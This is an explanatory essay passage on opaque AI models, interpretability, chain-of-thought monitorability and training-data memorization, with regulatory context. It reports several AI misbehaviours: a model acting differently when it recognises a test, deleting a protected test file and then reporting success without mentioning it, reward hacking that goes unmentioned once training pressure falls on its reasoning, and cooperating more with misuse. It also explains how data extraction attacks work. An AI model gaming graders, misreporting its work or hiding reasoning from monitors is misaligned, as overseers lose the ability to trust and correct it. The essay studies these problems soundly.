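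A system can have one of these problems without the others. Nobody can follow a large language model's computations in detail, but its written reasoning may still reveal a great deal about what it is doing. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it.

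Frontier developers withhold information too. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although at a summit in Seoul the year before it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies on this kind of openness. Its *Google Transparency Report*, for example, gives Google a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. A high score means that outsiders know more about how a company built its model, but even the company may not understand how the model works.

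When a developer is secretive, a regulator or customer can demand the documents, which is more direct than restricting the system. The case for restriction is more interesting when the developer doesn't have the information either.

### The argument for restricting opaque systems

The pneumonia researchers' reasoning can serve as a general argument:

1. Tests cover only some of the situations that a system will meet.
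2. People who inspect how a system works can find faults that the tests miss.
3. Nobody can inspect an opaque system in this way.
4. So people should limit its use where an undiscovered fault could do serious harm.

The first premise is true. A test of 1,000 random requests will probably miss a fault that affects one request in 10,000, but the fault will occur about 1,000 times in a service that handles 10 million requests. A developer can find more of these rare faults by running more tests, but more tests of the same kind would never have found the asthma error, because the test data contained it too. The argument is therefore strongest when the test differs from real use in some systematic way that nobody has noticed.

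The second premise needs a qualification, because inspection only works if someone recognises the fault when they see it. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. The newer model also gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nobody had measured. Doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy, so the pattern makes sense, but it would seem absurd to someone who didn't know this. A reader without medical training could easily accept a dangerous pattern or delete a useful one. A language model deals with almost every subject, so nobody would have the expertise to check everything even if all of it were readable.

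The argument calls for limits only where the stakes are high, which leaves many uses unrestricted. An opaque model that recommends films, for example, could make a mistake like the asthma one without causing serious harm.

### Explanations added afterwards

Companies would often prefer to keep an accurate but opaque model and add an explanation of its decisions. This usually means building a second, simpler model that imitates the original and using it to explain those decisions.

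Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because a simple model that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. If the simple model agrees with the original 90% of the time, its explanation is misleading in one case out of ten, and readers can't tell which cases those are. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that both models reach their answers in the same way. ProPublica, a news organisation, imitated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and claimed that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, so the imitation could get similar results from different information.

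Other explanations give too little information to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected an image classifier's answer. Rudin shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the map for why it might be a husky looks essentially the same as the map for why it might be a flute.

Rudin's alternative is to use a readable model from the start. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors into account. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS's longer questionnaire also leaves more room for mistakes. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one error.

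Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the company must prove that no readable model performs nearly as well, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

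This seems right for predictions based on a table of facts, such as age, previous arrests or blood pressure. Rudin had worked on many such problems without finding one that needed an opaque model. But the rule applies only where a readable model can do the job, and no readable model can write software or hold a conversation as well as a language model. The rule would stop a court from using a chatbot to predict who is likely to reoffend when three simple rules would be enough, but it gives no reason to withhold the chatbot from release.

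Rudin may also underrate imperfect explanations. In one of the paper's examples, a network that read chest X-rays relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine. Rudin accepts that even an explanation added afterwards would have revealed this. An explanation that is wrong one time in ten is a poor basis for sentencing someone, but it may be good enough for finding faults.

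### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though it is still uncertain why it works. Persuasive explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because theory suggested that this would stop the cancer coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. If careful testing is a better guide than understanding, a hospital that rejects the more accurate model because it can't understand how the model works may be letting patients die unnecessarily.

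In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard defend interpretable systems against the charge, made by some writers, that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice".

The comparison with aspirin is a good answer to anyone who wants an explanation for its own sake, but it is less convincing against the pneumonia researchers, who lacked the kind of evidence a drug trial provides. In a drug trial, people take the drug and researchers see what happens to them. The neural networks had only predicted what had already happened to patients in old records, and no hospital had yet used them to decide whom to send home. The project had hoped to run a clinical trial, which could have supplied this evidence, but testing a model with unknown faults could have killed some of the patients.

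Opacity matters more when a developer can't safely test a system in the conditions where people will use it. A developer can run a spam filter on real email for a week with little harm, but nobody can run a comparable trial of whether a model would sabotage a power station if it had the chance.

### What the law requires

Some laws require an explanation whether or not the system is accurate. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give reasons when they turn someone down. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), from the US consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), covers lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) summarised it, a lender may not use an opaque algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate and specific reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender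 can't tick a reason on the standard form unless that reason is specific and was one of the main reasons for the decision.

This rule comes as close as any of these to making opacity a release criterion, because a lender that can't say accurately why the model rejected someone can't use the model. It also makes Rudin's objection a legal problem, since an explanation method that is wrong for one applicant in ten gives that applicant inaccurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular, its guidance on complex algorithms, in May 2025, but the Act still requires lenders to give reasons.

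In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Rudin complained that the law left unclear whether explanations had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone these rules. Developers must make such systems transparent enough for the businesses using them to interpret their output properly. People affected by certain decisions can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

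The European rules do not require a readable model. A bank could meet the second duty by explaining how it used a score, even if no one knew exactly how the model calculated it.

### Interpretability tests on Claude Mythos Preview

Nobody can read a frontier model the way a doctor reads the pneumonia graphs, so interpretability researchers look for particular signals in its internal activations. Anthropic used two such methods on Mythos Preview. One translates activations into short descriptions in plain English. The other, called a probe, finds how activations differ between prompts that mention a test and similar prompts that don't, then looks for that difference in other activations.

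Anthropic wanted to know whether the model recognised tests without saying so. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass every behavioural test, and the developer would learn very little from the results about how the model behaves with customers.

In one scenario, a simulated customer of an illegal online market tried to buy highly enriched uranium. Mythos Preview refused. In its written reasoning, it discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test, but its translated activations described a safety evaluation.

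Anthropic found signs of this unspoken awareness in about 29% of conversations from its main set of behavioural tests, after removing those in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. Only 7.6% of individual replies showed awareness, whether spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were unclear. In transcripts of ordinary coding work by Anthropic's staff, the proportion was only about 0.3%. The signal therefore seems to distinguish tests from routine work, although Anthropic cautions that false alarms may be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

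To check whether awareness of being tested improved the model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with it in an earlier version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. It still behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. The original test results had probably made the model look slightly better behaved than it was, but not enough to change how it compared with its predecessors.

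The researchers also found a few episodes during training in which the model's activations represented how a grader would score the work, but its written reasoning didn't mention it. In one, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify it, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen an argument that the file was redundant.

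These methods are still rough. The probe's results matched the translated descriptions only weakly. In the case of the deleted file, another method found signs that the model knew it was breaking rules, but no signs that it was paying attention to a grader. Anthropic did not check whether the signals in the training episodes had caused the behaviour. It had never applied the new measurement to an earlier model, so it is not known whether 29% is an improvement.

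The findings didn't change who got access to the model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic considered the 29% figure low enough, together with its other evidence, to believe it understood the model's behaviour reasonably well. Interpretability researchers had taken part in the 24-hour review before staff began using the model more widely, so their work could have delayed that wider use.

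Anthropic didn't say what figure would have been too high, and other testers have drawn a different conclusion from similar numbers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given so much awareness and only a few days of testing. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Apollo counted awareness that the model expressed, whereas Anthropic's 29% was unspoken. In both cases, though, the testers had no agreed rule for deciding how far to trust a good result.

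### Monitorability as a release criterion

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations. Many recent models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second program can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that developers should take advantage of this while they can.

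Two reasons have been given to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. On a hard enough task, a model of the current type has to write down intermediate steps because it can't do all of them internally. On easier tasks, it often writes them down anyway, out of something like habit. The first reason is more reliable, since training can change a habit. But even on a hard task, the model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

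Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and take them into account when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They gave three examples of how this might work:

- A developer considering a new design that doesn't reason in readable text could ask whether to go ahead at all, and explain its decision in the system card if it releases the model.
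- A developer whose model becomes less monitorable during training could go back to an earlier saved version.
- A developer could accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

The proposal offers some actions but no threshold, and its authors say plainly that nobody yet knows how much monitorability is enough.

Measurement has progressed further. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade a model's reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). The method costs little to run, and developers can use it to track changes from one model to the next.

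OpenAI uses a more direct test. It collects cases of a model misbehaving and measures the share that a monitor catches, which is called recall. It runs the test with a monitor that sees only the model's reasoning, one that sees only its actions, and one that sees both. Comparing the results shows how much the reasoning adds. This measurement is more relevant to a release decision, but it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought to include, and recall doesn't count false alarms.

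A high score also has limits as evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues warn that innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence if the model could have done the harmful part of its thinking without writing it out.

### Astra's release

Astra was the first big test of the proposal. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model was substantially less monitorable than earlier models, and released it anyway.

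Part of the change is that Astra depends less on written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented it from reasoning in text, it could still do a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors. Tests by the UK's AISI suggested that the length of task it could complete without written reasoning had grown about tenfold. This weakens the more reliable of the two reasons for trusting written reasoning, because fewer tasks now require it.

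OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid meaningful reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the most demanding kinds of misbehaviour should still leave traces. For many severe harms, a monitor doesn't need to see the model's reasoning, because the actions are incriminating enough. The reasoning matters most when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. For example, if a model does poor work on a safety experiment, its actions alone may not show whether it was trying.

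OpenAI said it released Astra because the model respected safety and security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This resembles the third example from Korbak and colleagues, except that they imagined a small loss of monitorability and OpenAI described a substantial one.

Lower monitorability may also weaken the evidence that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious problems with Astra and 73 with Sol. If that monitor read the models' reasoning, as OpenAI's production monitor does, a model that revealed less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the serious problems are things like deleting data without permission, which are visible in a model's actions. But because a loss of monitorability can make other safety results look better than they are, a developer should check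 for this effect before deciding that those results make up for the loss.

OpenAI warned that if monitorability declines in the same way in future models, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many forms of misbehaviour. It did not say how far monitorability would have to fall before OpenAI held a model back.

### How training can hide misbehaviour

OpenAI didn't know why Astra's reasoning had become less trustworthy, but it was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what can happen when a developer applies such pressure. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

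Google looked back at a small training run, not part of any product, in which the process that rewarded and penalised the model had access to its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a good score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, so anyone monitoring only the words would have thought the problem was going away.

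Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, became 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to that process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

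The exact figures from this one small run may not apply to larger models, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. Other developers can make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic disclosed an incident that could have affected how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their reasoning, although it still found Mythos Preview's reasoning generally readable and a good guide to its actions.

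To judge a model's monitorability, a developer has to learn what the model did from a source other than its reasoning, then check whether the reasoning revealed it. Reading the reasoning and finding little to worry about isn't enough. The judgment also requires knowing how the model was trained, which outsiders usually don't know.

Training can apparently improve monitorability as well. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that models trained specifically to make their reasoning informative became easier to monitor, including some whose monitorability had already declined. The paper leaves open whether the gains last through further training or hold up when a model tries to avoid detection. If developers use monitorability scores to decide on releases, they will also have a reason to train for higher scores. They would then need a separate test, kept out of training, to check whether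 a higher score still means more informative reasoning.

Some models came out before anyone could run the relevant test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy. Cheng adds that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### Restricting uses instead of users

There seems to be no public case of a developer withholding a frontier model mainly because it was opaque. The best-known restriction, on Mythos Preview, concerned its hacking ability, and Astra was released even though it had become harder to monitor.

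Nobody can fully follow the computations of any frontier model, so a strict rule against opacity would rule out all of them. Monitorability varies more between models and would be a more practical criterion, but developers have not agreed on a minimum. Monitorability may also have influenced some decisions that outsiders never saw. If a developer goes back to an earlier version of a model during training, as Korbak and colleagues suggested, the public sees only the version the developer kept.

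Limiting access to selected users would be an odd response to opacity. It makes sense for hacking ability, because the danger comes mainly from what the user intends, but an opaque model can fail even an honest user. The pneumonia researchers trusted the doctors but ruled out using the networks to decide which patients could go home.

Developers could likewise leave an opaque model widely available but limit what it may do without supervision. Anthropic similarly urged its Mythos Preview partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse. It did so because earlier versions had behaved recklessly, not because the model was opaque, but the same limit would suit an opaque model. For Astra, the limit should apply first to safety research, where someone should check the model's work independently because neither its actions nor its reasoning would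 reliably show that it had done the work badly on purpose.

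## Personal data memorized in training

An opaque model can reveal someone's phone number to a stranger even when its work is supervised. The smaller version of Heron, the invented model, leaked a customer's number because it had memorized a support email in its training data, meaning it had stored the text and could reproduce it.

### Why models memorize

During training, a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. Most of these adjustments teach general patterns, such as the way thousands of support emails begin. But no general pattern predicts one customer's phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting the number by memorizing it.

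Each time the same text comes up in training, the program adjusts the model's parameters again in the same direction. The model therefore memorizes an email signature quoted in 50 replies much more strongly than one that appears once. Larger models also memorize more, presumably because they have more parameters to store such details.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia, a family of open models, on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, the internal correspondence of a failed American energy company. Given the start of each passage, larger models reproduced the next part more often: 0.76% of cases for the model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3% for 2.8 billion and 3.07% for 12 billion. In a separate test, phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they appeared in the training data.

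Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates and keeping personal data out of the training set. The draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, suggests skipping websites built around certain kinds of data and filtering out strings in recognisable formats. Such a filter would have removed the phone number from Heron's training data, but not a sentence about the customer's illness.

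### Three kinds of test

| Test | What the tester does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Gives the model the start of a training text, or an almost empty prompt, and compares its output with the training data | The model can reproduce the text |
| Membership inference | Checks whether the model finds a record less surprising than similar records from outside the training data | The record was probably in the training data |
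| Planted strings | Adds invented secrets to the training data and later checks whether the model prefers them to random alternatives | This way of training makes a model store such text |

Membership inference matters when a record's presence in the training data is itself sensitive. If a developer trained Heron on emails to a debt advice service, anyone who could show that a particular email was in the training data would know that its sender had asked for help with debt, even if the model never repeated any of the email. But membership inference results are hard to interpret, because a model may assign an email a high probability just because it resembles thousands of others.

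Developers can test for memorization by planting random strings in the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) reports early experiments with this method. Suppose a developer adds one email containing a random six-digit code that appears nowhere else in the data. There are a million possible codes. If the trained model ranks the real one as the third most likely, an attacker who tries codes in the model's order needs three guesses, compared with about 500,000 on average without the model. The developer can also plant one code once and another 20 times to measure the effect of repetition. Outsiders can't use this test on a finished model because the strings must be planted before training.

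### What extraction tests have found

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages. They had it generate a very large number of texts, picked out 1,800 that looked likely to be memorized, and confirmed 604 separate pieces of training text among them. Some contained real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, including strings that appeared in only one training document. OpenAI had said it staged the release because of concerns about deceptive and abusive text, and the weights had been public for more than a year by the time of this attack.

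An attacker can extract personal data from a model without knowing any of the training text. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. The answers contained an average of 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails. The researchers counted only addresses they could find in the training data. This check is essential because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address, and many of these addresses don't exist.

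These addresses were already public, so one can make a marginal-risk argument that the model revealed little that people couldn't find with a search engine. The argument is reasonable for a company's contact page but weak for a web page that its owner has since deleted. It doesn't apply to Heron's support emails, which were never public.

Google's own figures for newer models are much lower. The report on *Gemma 2* (2024), a family of open models, gives a memorization rate below 0.1%. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the next generation memorized long passages at a much lower rate than any earlier model, and that Google saw no personal information in the memorized text. Google reported the same for its main commercial models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), though it said only that the rate was below what its test could detect.

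These results are encouraging, but Google looked for personal information only in outputs it had already classified as memorized. That classification includes near copies, which in Gemma 3 were about 24 times as common as exact ones. A medical history with a few words changed can reveal as much as the original, but a phone number with one wrong digit no longer reaches its owner.

Not every developer reports such a test. The table of contents in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview has no heading on personal data, so someone whose emails are in the training data can't easily find out whether Anthropic tested the model for memorized personal data.

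### One attempt or a thousand

In the standard extraction test, a tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether the next 50 tokens it generates match the passage. The model picks the most likely token at every step, so it always produces the same output and one attempt is enough. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), this yes-or-no test is standard in release reports for frontier models.

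Chatbots usually choose at random among the likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The standard test always takes the most likely token. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which the largest Pythia model got the first 36 tokens of a passage right but ranked the correct 37th token second. The model therefore produced a wrong token under the standard test, and the passage counted as safe. With random choice, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

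They therefore measure the probability of extracting a text within a given number of attempts. If one attempt yields the text with probability *q*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose Heron gives a certain customer's phone number once in 1,000 attempts, so *q* = 0.001. An attacker who tries 1,000 times succeeds with probability

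1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

A test that makes only one attempt would usually miss the memorized phone number. An attacker who gets 1,000 answers still has to work out which number is right, but may only need to call a few of them.

The number of people in the data matters too. If 10,000 customers each have *q* = 0.001, an attacker who makes one attempt for each of them can expect to get about ten numbers. A tester who makes one attempt for each of 200 of these customers has an 82% chance of finding nothing.

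On the Enron passages, repeated attempts raised the highest extraction rate from 1.3% to 9.04% for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 3.07% to 16.07% for the 12-billion-parameter one. Hayes and colleagues checked whether so many attempts would produce any email by chance. For 4.4% of passages from emails in its training data, the smaller model had at least a 90% chance of producing the passage within 500,000 attempts. The share was 0.3% for emails it had never seen, so nearly all of the matches came from memorization.

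The single-attempt test can also rank models in the wrong order. In that test, Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size, but GPT-Neo leaked more with repeated attempts. A developer who relied on the single-attempt test to choose between two versions of a model could release the one that leaks more.

The standard test can also exaggerate the risk. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary user would need more than 17 attempts to have a 50% chance of extracting as many passages as the standard test counts. A company that hosts its model can therefore lower the risk by limiting attempts. If Heron's developer allows ten, the chance of extracting the customer's number falls from 63% to about 1%. But an attacker with 100 accounts can bring it back to 63%, and nobody can limit attempts once people have downloaded the weights.

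Hayes and colleagues suggest that developers estimate how many attempts an attacker could feasibly make, and ensure that extracting memorized text would take more attempts than that. They deliberately recommend no figure, since a developer might accept easy extraction of stock phrases but not of personal data. Developers can use the method to measure a model against a release criterion, but they have to set the threshold themselves and decide what to do when a model fails to meet it.

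### Differential privacy

Even a very large test can miss many memorized passages. Suppose testers draw a million 100-token passages at random from a training set of 13 trillion tokens, and the model reproduces none of them. By the calculation used earlier for Heron's failed break-ins, the true rate could still be about 3 in a million. The training set holds 130 billion such passages, so the model could have memorized about 390,000 of them.

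Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about the training process, and it doesn't depend on which passages someone happened to test. It requires that the process be almost as likely to produce any given result whether or not a particular record is in the data. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ by one record, *M* the training process, and *S* any set of possible results. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

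Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for cases where the first part of the limit fails.

Suppose a version of Heron trained without a customer's email would guess the customer's ten-digit phone number once in 10 billion attempts. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so a version trained on the email would give the right number with a probability of at most about 7.4 in 10 billion, plus δ. If δ is also about one in 10 billion, the total is below one in a billion, and the attacker's 1,000 attempts would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing the number.

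To get this guarantee, the training program limits how far any one record can change the parameters at each step, and adds random noise to the combined change. The model still learns what thousands of records have in common, but mostly not what only one record contains. In *The Secret Sharer*, models trained this way showed no memorization of a string planted in their training data. The best private model's error measure was 10% higher than the ordinary model's, and training took 10 to 100 times as long.

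### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-weight language model that Google trained with differential privacy throughout. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in 10 billion, and it applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Google then ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages and detected no memorization, even counting near copies. All the ordinary Gemma models had shown some memorization. On its own, the test would leave the same doubt as the calculation above, but it supports a guarantee that already limits what anyone can extract.

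The price was a much less capable model.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap may have other causes, since Gemma 3 is a newer design. But part of the loss in general knowledge is probably unavoidable, because private training treats a fact that appears in only one document the same way whether it is an obscure football result or somebody's phone number.

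The guarantee also covers each sequence separately, so it is weaker for text that appears more than once. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though for most sources the figure was below three. For a phone number in seven sequences, the factor of 7.4 becomes e^14, or about 1.2 million. In the Heron example, the limit on the attacker's chance per attempt would rise from less than one in a billion to about one in 7,000. That is the worst case, but people whose details appear in many documents do get less protection.

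No company is likely to accept a five-year setback in a frontier model. Heron's developer can reduce the setback by training normally on public text and using differential privacy only for the support emails. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security, because it may already have memorized personal data from the public text. They are right about the label, but the method would still protect the customers, who have the most to lose in this case.

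### When EU law treats a model as anonymous

None of the three company policies compared earlier has a threshold for memorized personal data, so a bad extraction result would not trigger any of their restrictions. Such a result can matter more under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a developer has much to gain if its model counts as anonymous.

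The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not always anonymous. Personal information may be "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and the model is not anonymous if someone could extract that information by means they are reasonably likely to use. Google's technical reports include a note that a model does not "contain" its training data in the sense of holding a copy, but for the EDPB, the form of storage doesn't determine whether a model is anonymous.

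A model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant:

- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

For a model to count as anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) test, the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must both be insignificant for every person in the training data. An average memorization rate therefore can't prove anonymity, since a model with a rate of 0.1% may still reproduce one person's data every time. Differential privacy is better evidence, and the EDPB lists it among the techniques regulators should look for. But VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers sequences, not people, so Google would still have to address the risk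 to people who appear in many sequences.

The EDPB also lists the attacks that a developer should test for, including membership inference and the repetition of training text. It warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attack tested. Regulators may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. They should also consider what someone could extract with direct access to the model, because a filter that blocks phone numbers in a chatbot's answers does not protect against a person who has the weights.

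Anonymity matters most when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. If the model still holds personal data, the unlawful training may make its later use unlawful too, depending on the case. Another company that wants to deploy the model should first check, to an appropriate extent, whether the developer broke the law. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier violation shouldn't affect that use. The result of an extraction test could therefore affect whether a company may keep offering a model in Europe.

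The EDPB didn't say how small a probability must be to count as insignificant. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights group EDRi told Euronews (2024) that national authorities had so much discretion that enforcement could become inconsistent. The criticism seems fair, because the board could at least have said how many attempts a test should allow. A single number for all personal data would make little sense, since a leaked diagnosis does more harm than a leaked work address.

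### Proposed changes to EU law

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) build on a recent ruling by the EU's highest court. The same data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in it and anonymous for one that can't. An organisation that passes data on for independent use should generally judge whether it is anonymous by considering whether those who will have access could identify anyone. The court had already applied this reasoning to a press release, which counted as personal data if investigative journalists could work out who it was about. If regulators reason the same way about models, a developer that publishes weights will have to consider what the most skilled people who download them could extract.

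A larger change may come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have given AI companies more freedom. The member states' governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the present definition instead, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

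They did accept a new article on AI. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article would let companies train and run AI models on personal data without consent if their legitimate interest outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Many companies already rely on this argument, but its legal status has been disputed. People would keep the right to object.

Health records and other sensitive data would get stricter treatment. They could be in the training data only incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A company could hardly show that it had done this without an extraction test, so the rule would give such tests a clear legal purpose. It could also cause trouble for developers that publish open weights,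 because they may be passing memorized data to third parties. These rules are not yet law. The European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

### Why regulators have stepped in

The best-known interventions so far rested on legal grounds or missing documents, and apparently none on an extraction test.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, told people too little about it and didn't check users' ages. A bug in the service, unrelated to memorization, had also shown some users other people's conversation titles that month.

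Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the DPC complained that it had not seen an impact assessment, a document setting out the risks to people's data. Google launched Bard in the EU the following month. In 2024, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into whether Google had carried out the required assessment before training its PaLM 2 model.

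Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Euronews (2025) wrote that the DPC ordered the company to halt. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025) describes a pause after the regulator found problems with the plan. This description fits better with the DPC's own account of its talks with companies. Meta later revised the plan, and the DPC asked it to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked.

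Nobody could have run an extraction test on that model, because Meta hadn't trained it yet. This is a good reason for regulators to start with documents and legal grounds, when they can still stop a company from collecting the data. A test can only show what a finished model has already memorized. But documents can't show how much a model has memorized, so a regulator that never asks for tests may approve a careful plan and still end up with a model that reveals personal data.

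Most of the DPC's influence is less visible. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from its formal inquiries, in which companies discuss products with it before launch. The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. The DPC (2025) reported that this led several companies to add safeguards before launching in the EU. The process probably prevents more harm than the occasional ban, but outsiders can't easily check what a company agreed to or whether anyone tested it.

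In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from which sources and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority found this answer inadequate and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order applied to DeepSeek's chatbot service, but the company had already published the weights of its main model, so people in Italy could still download them, along with any personal data the model had memorized.

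## Privacy risks from what a system can infer or disclose

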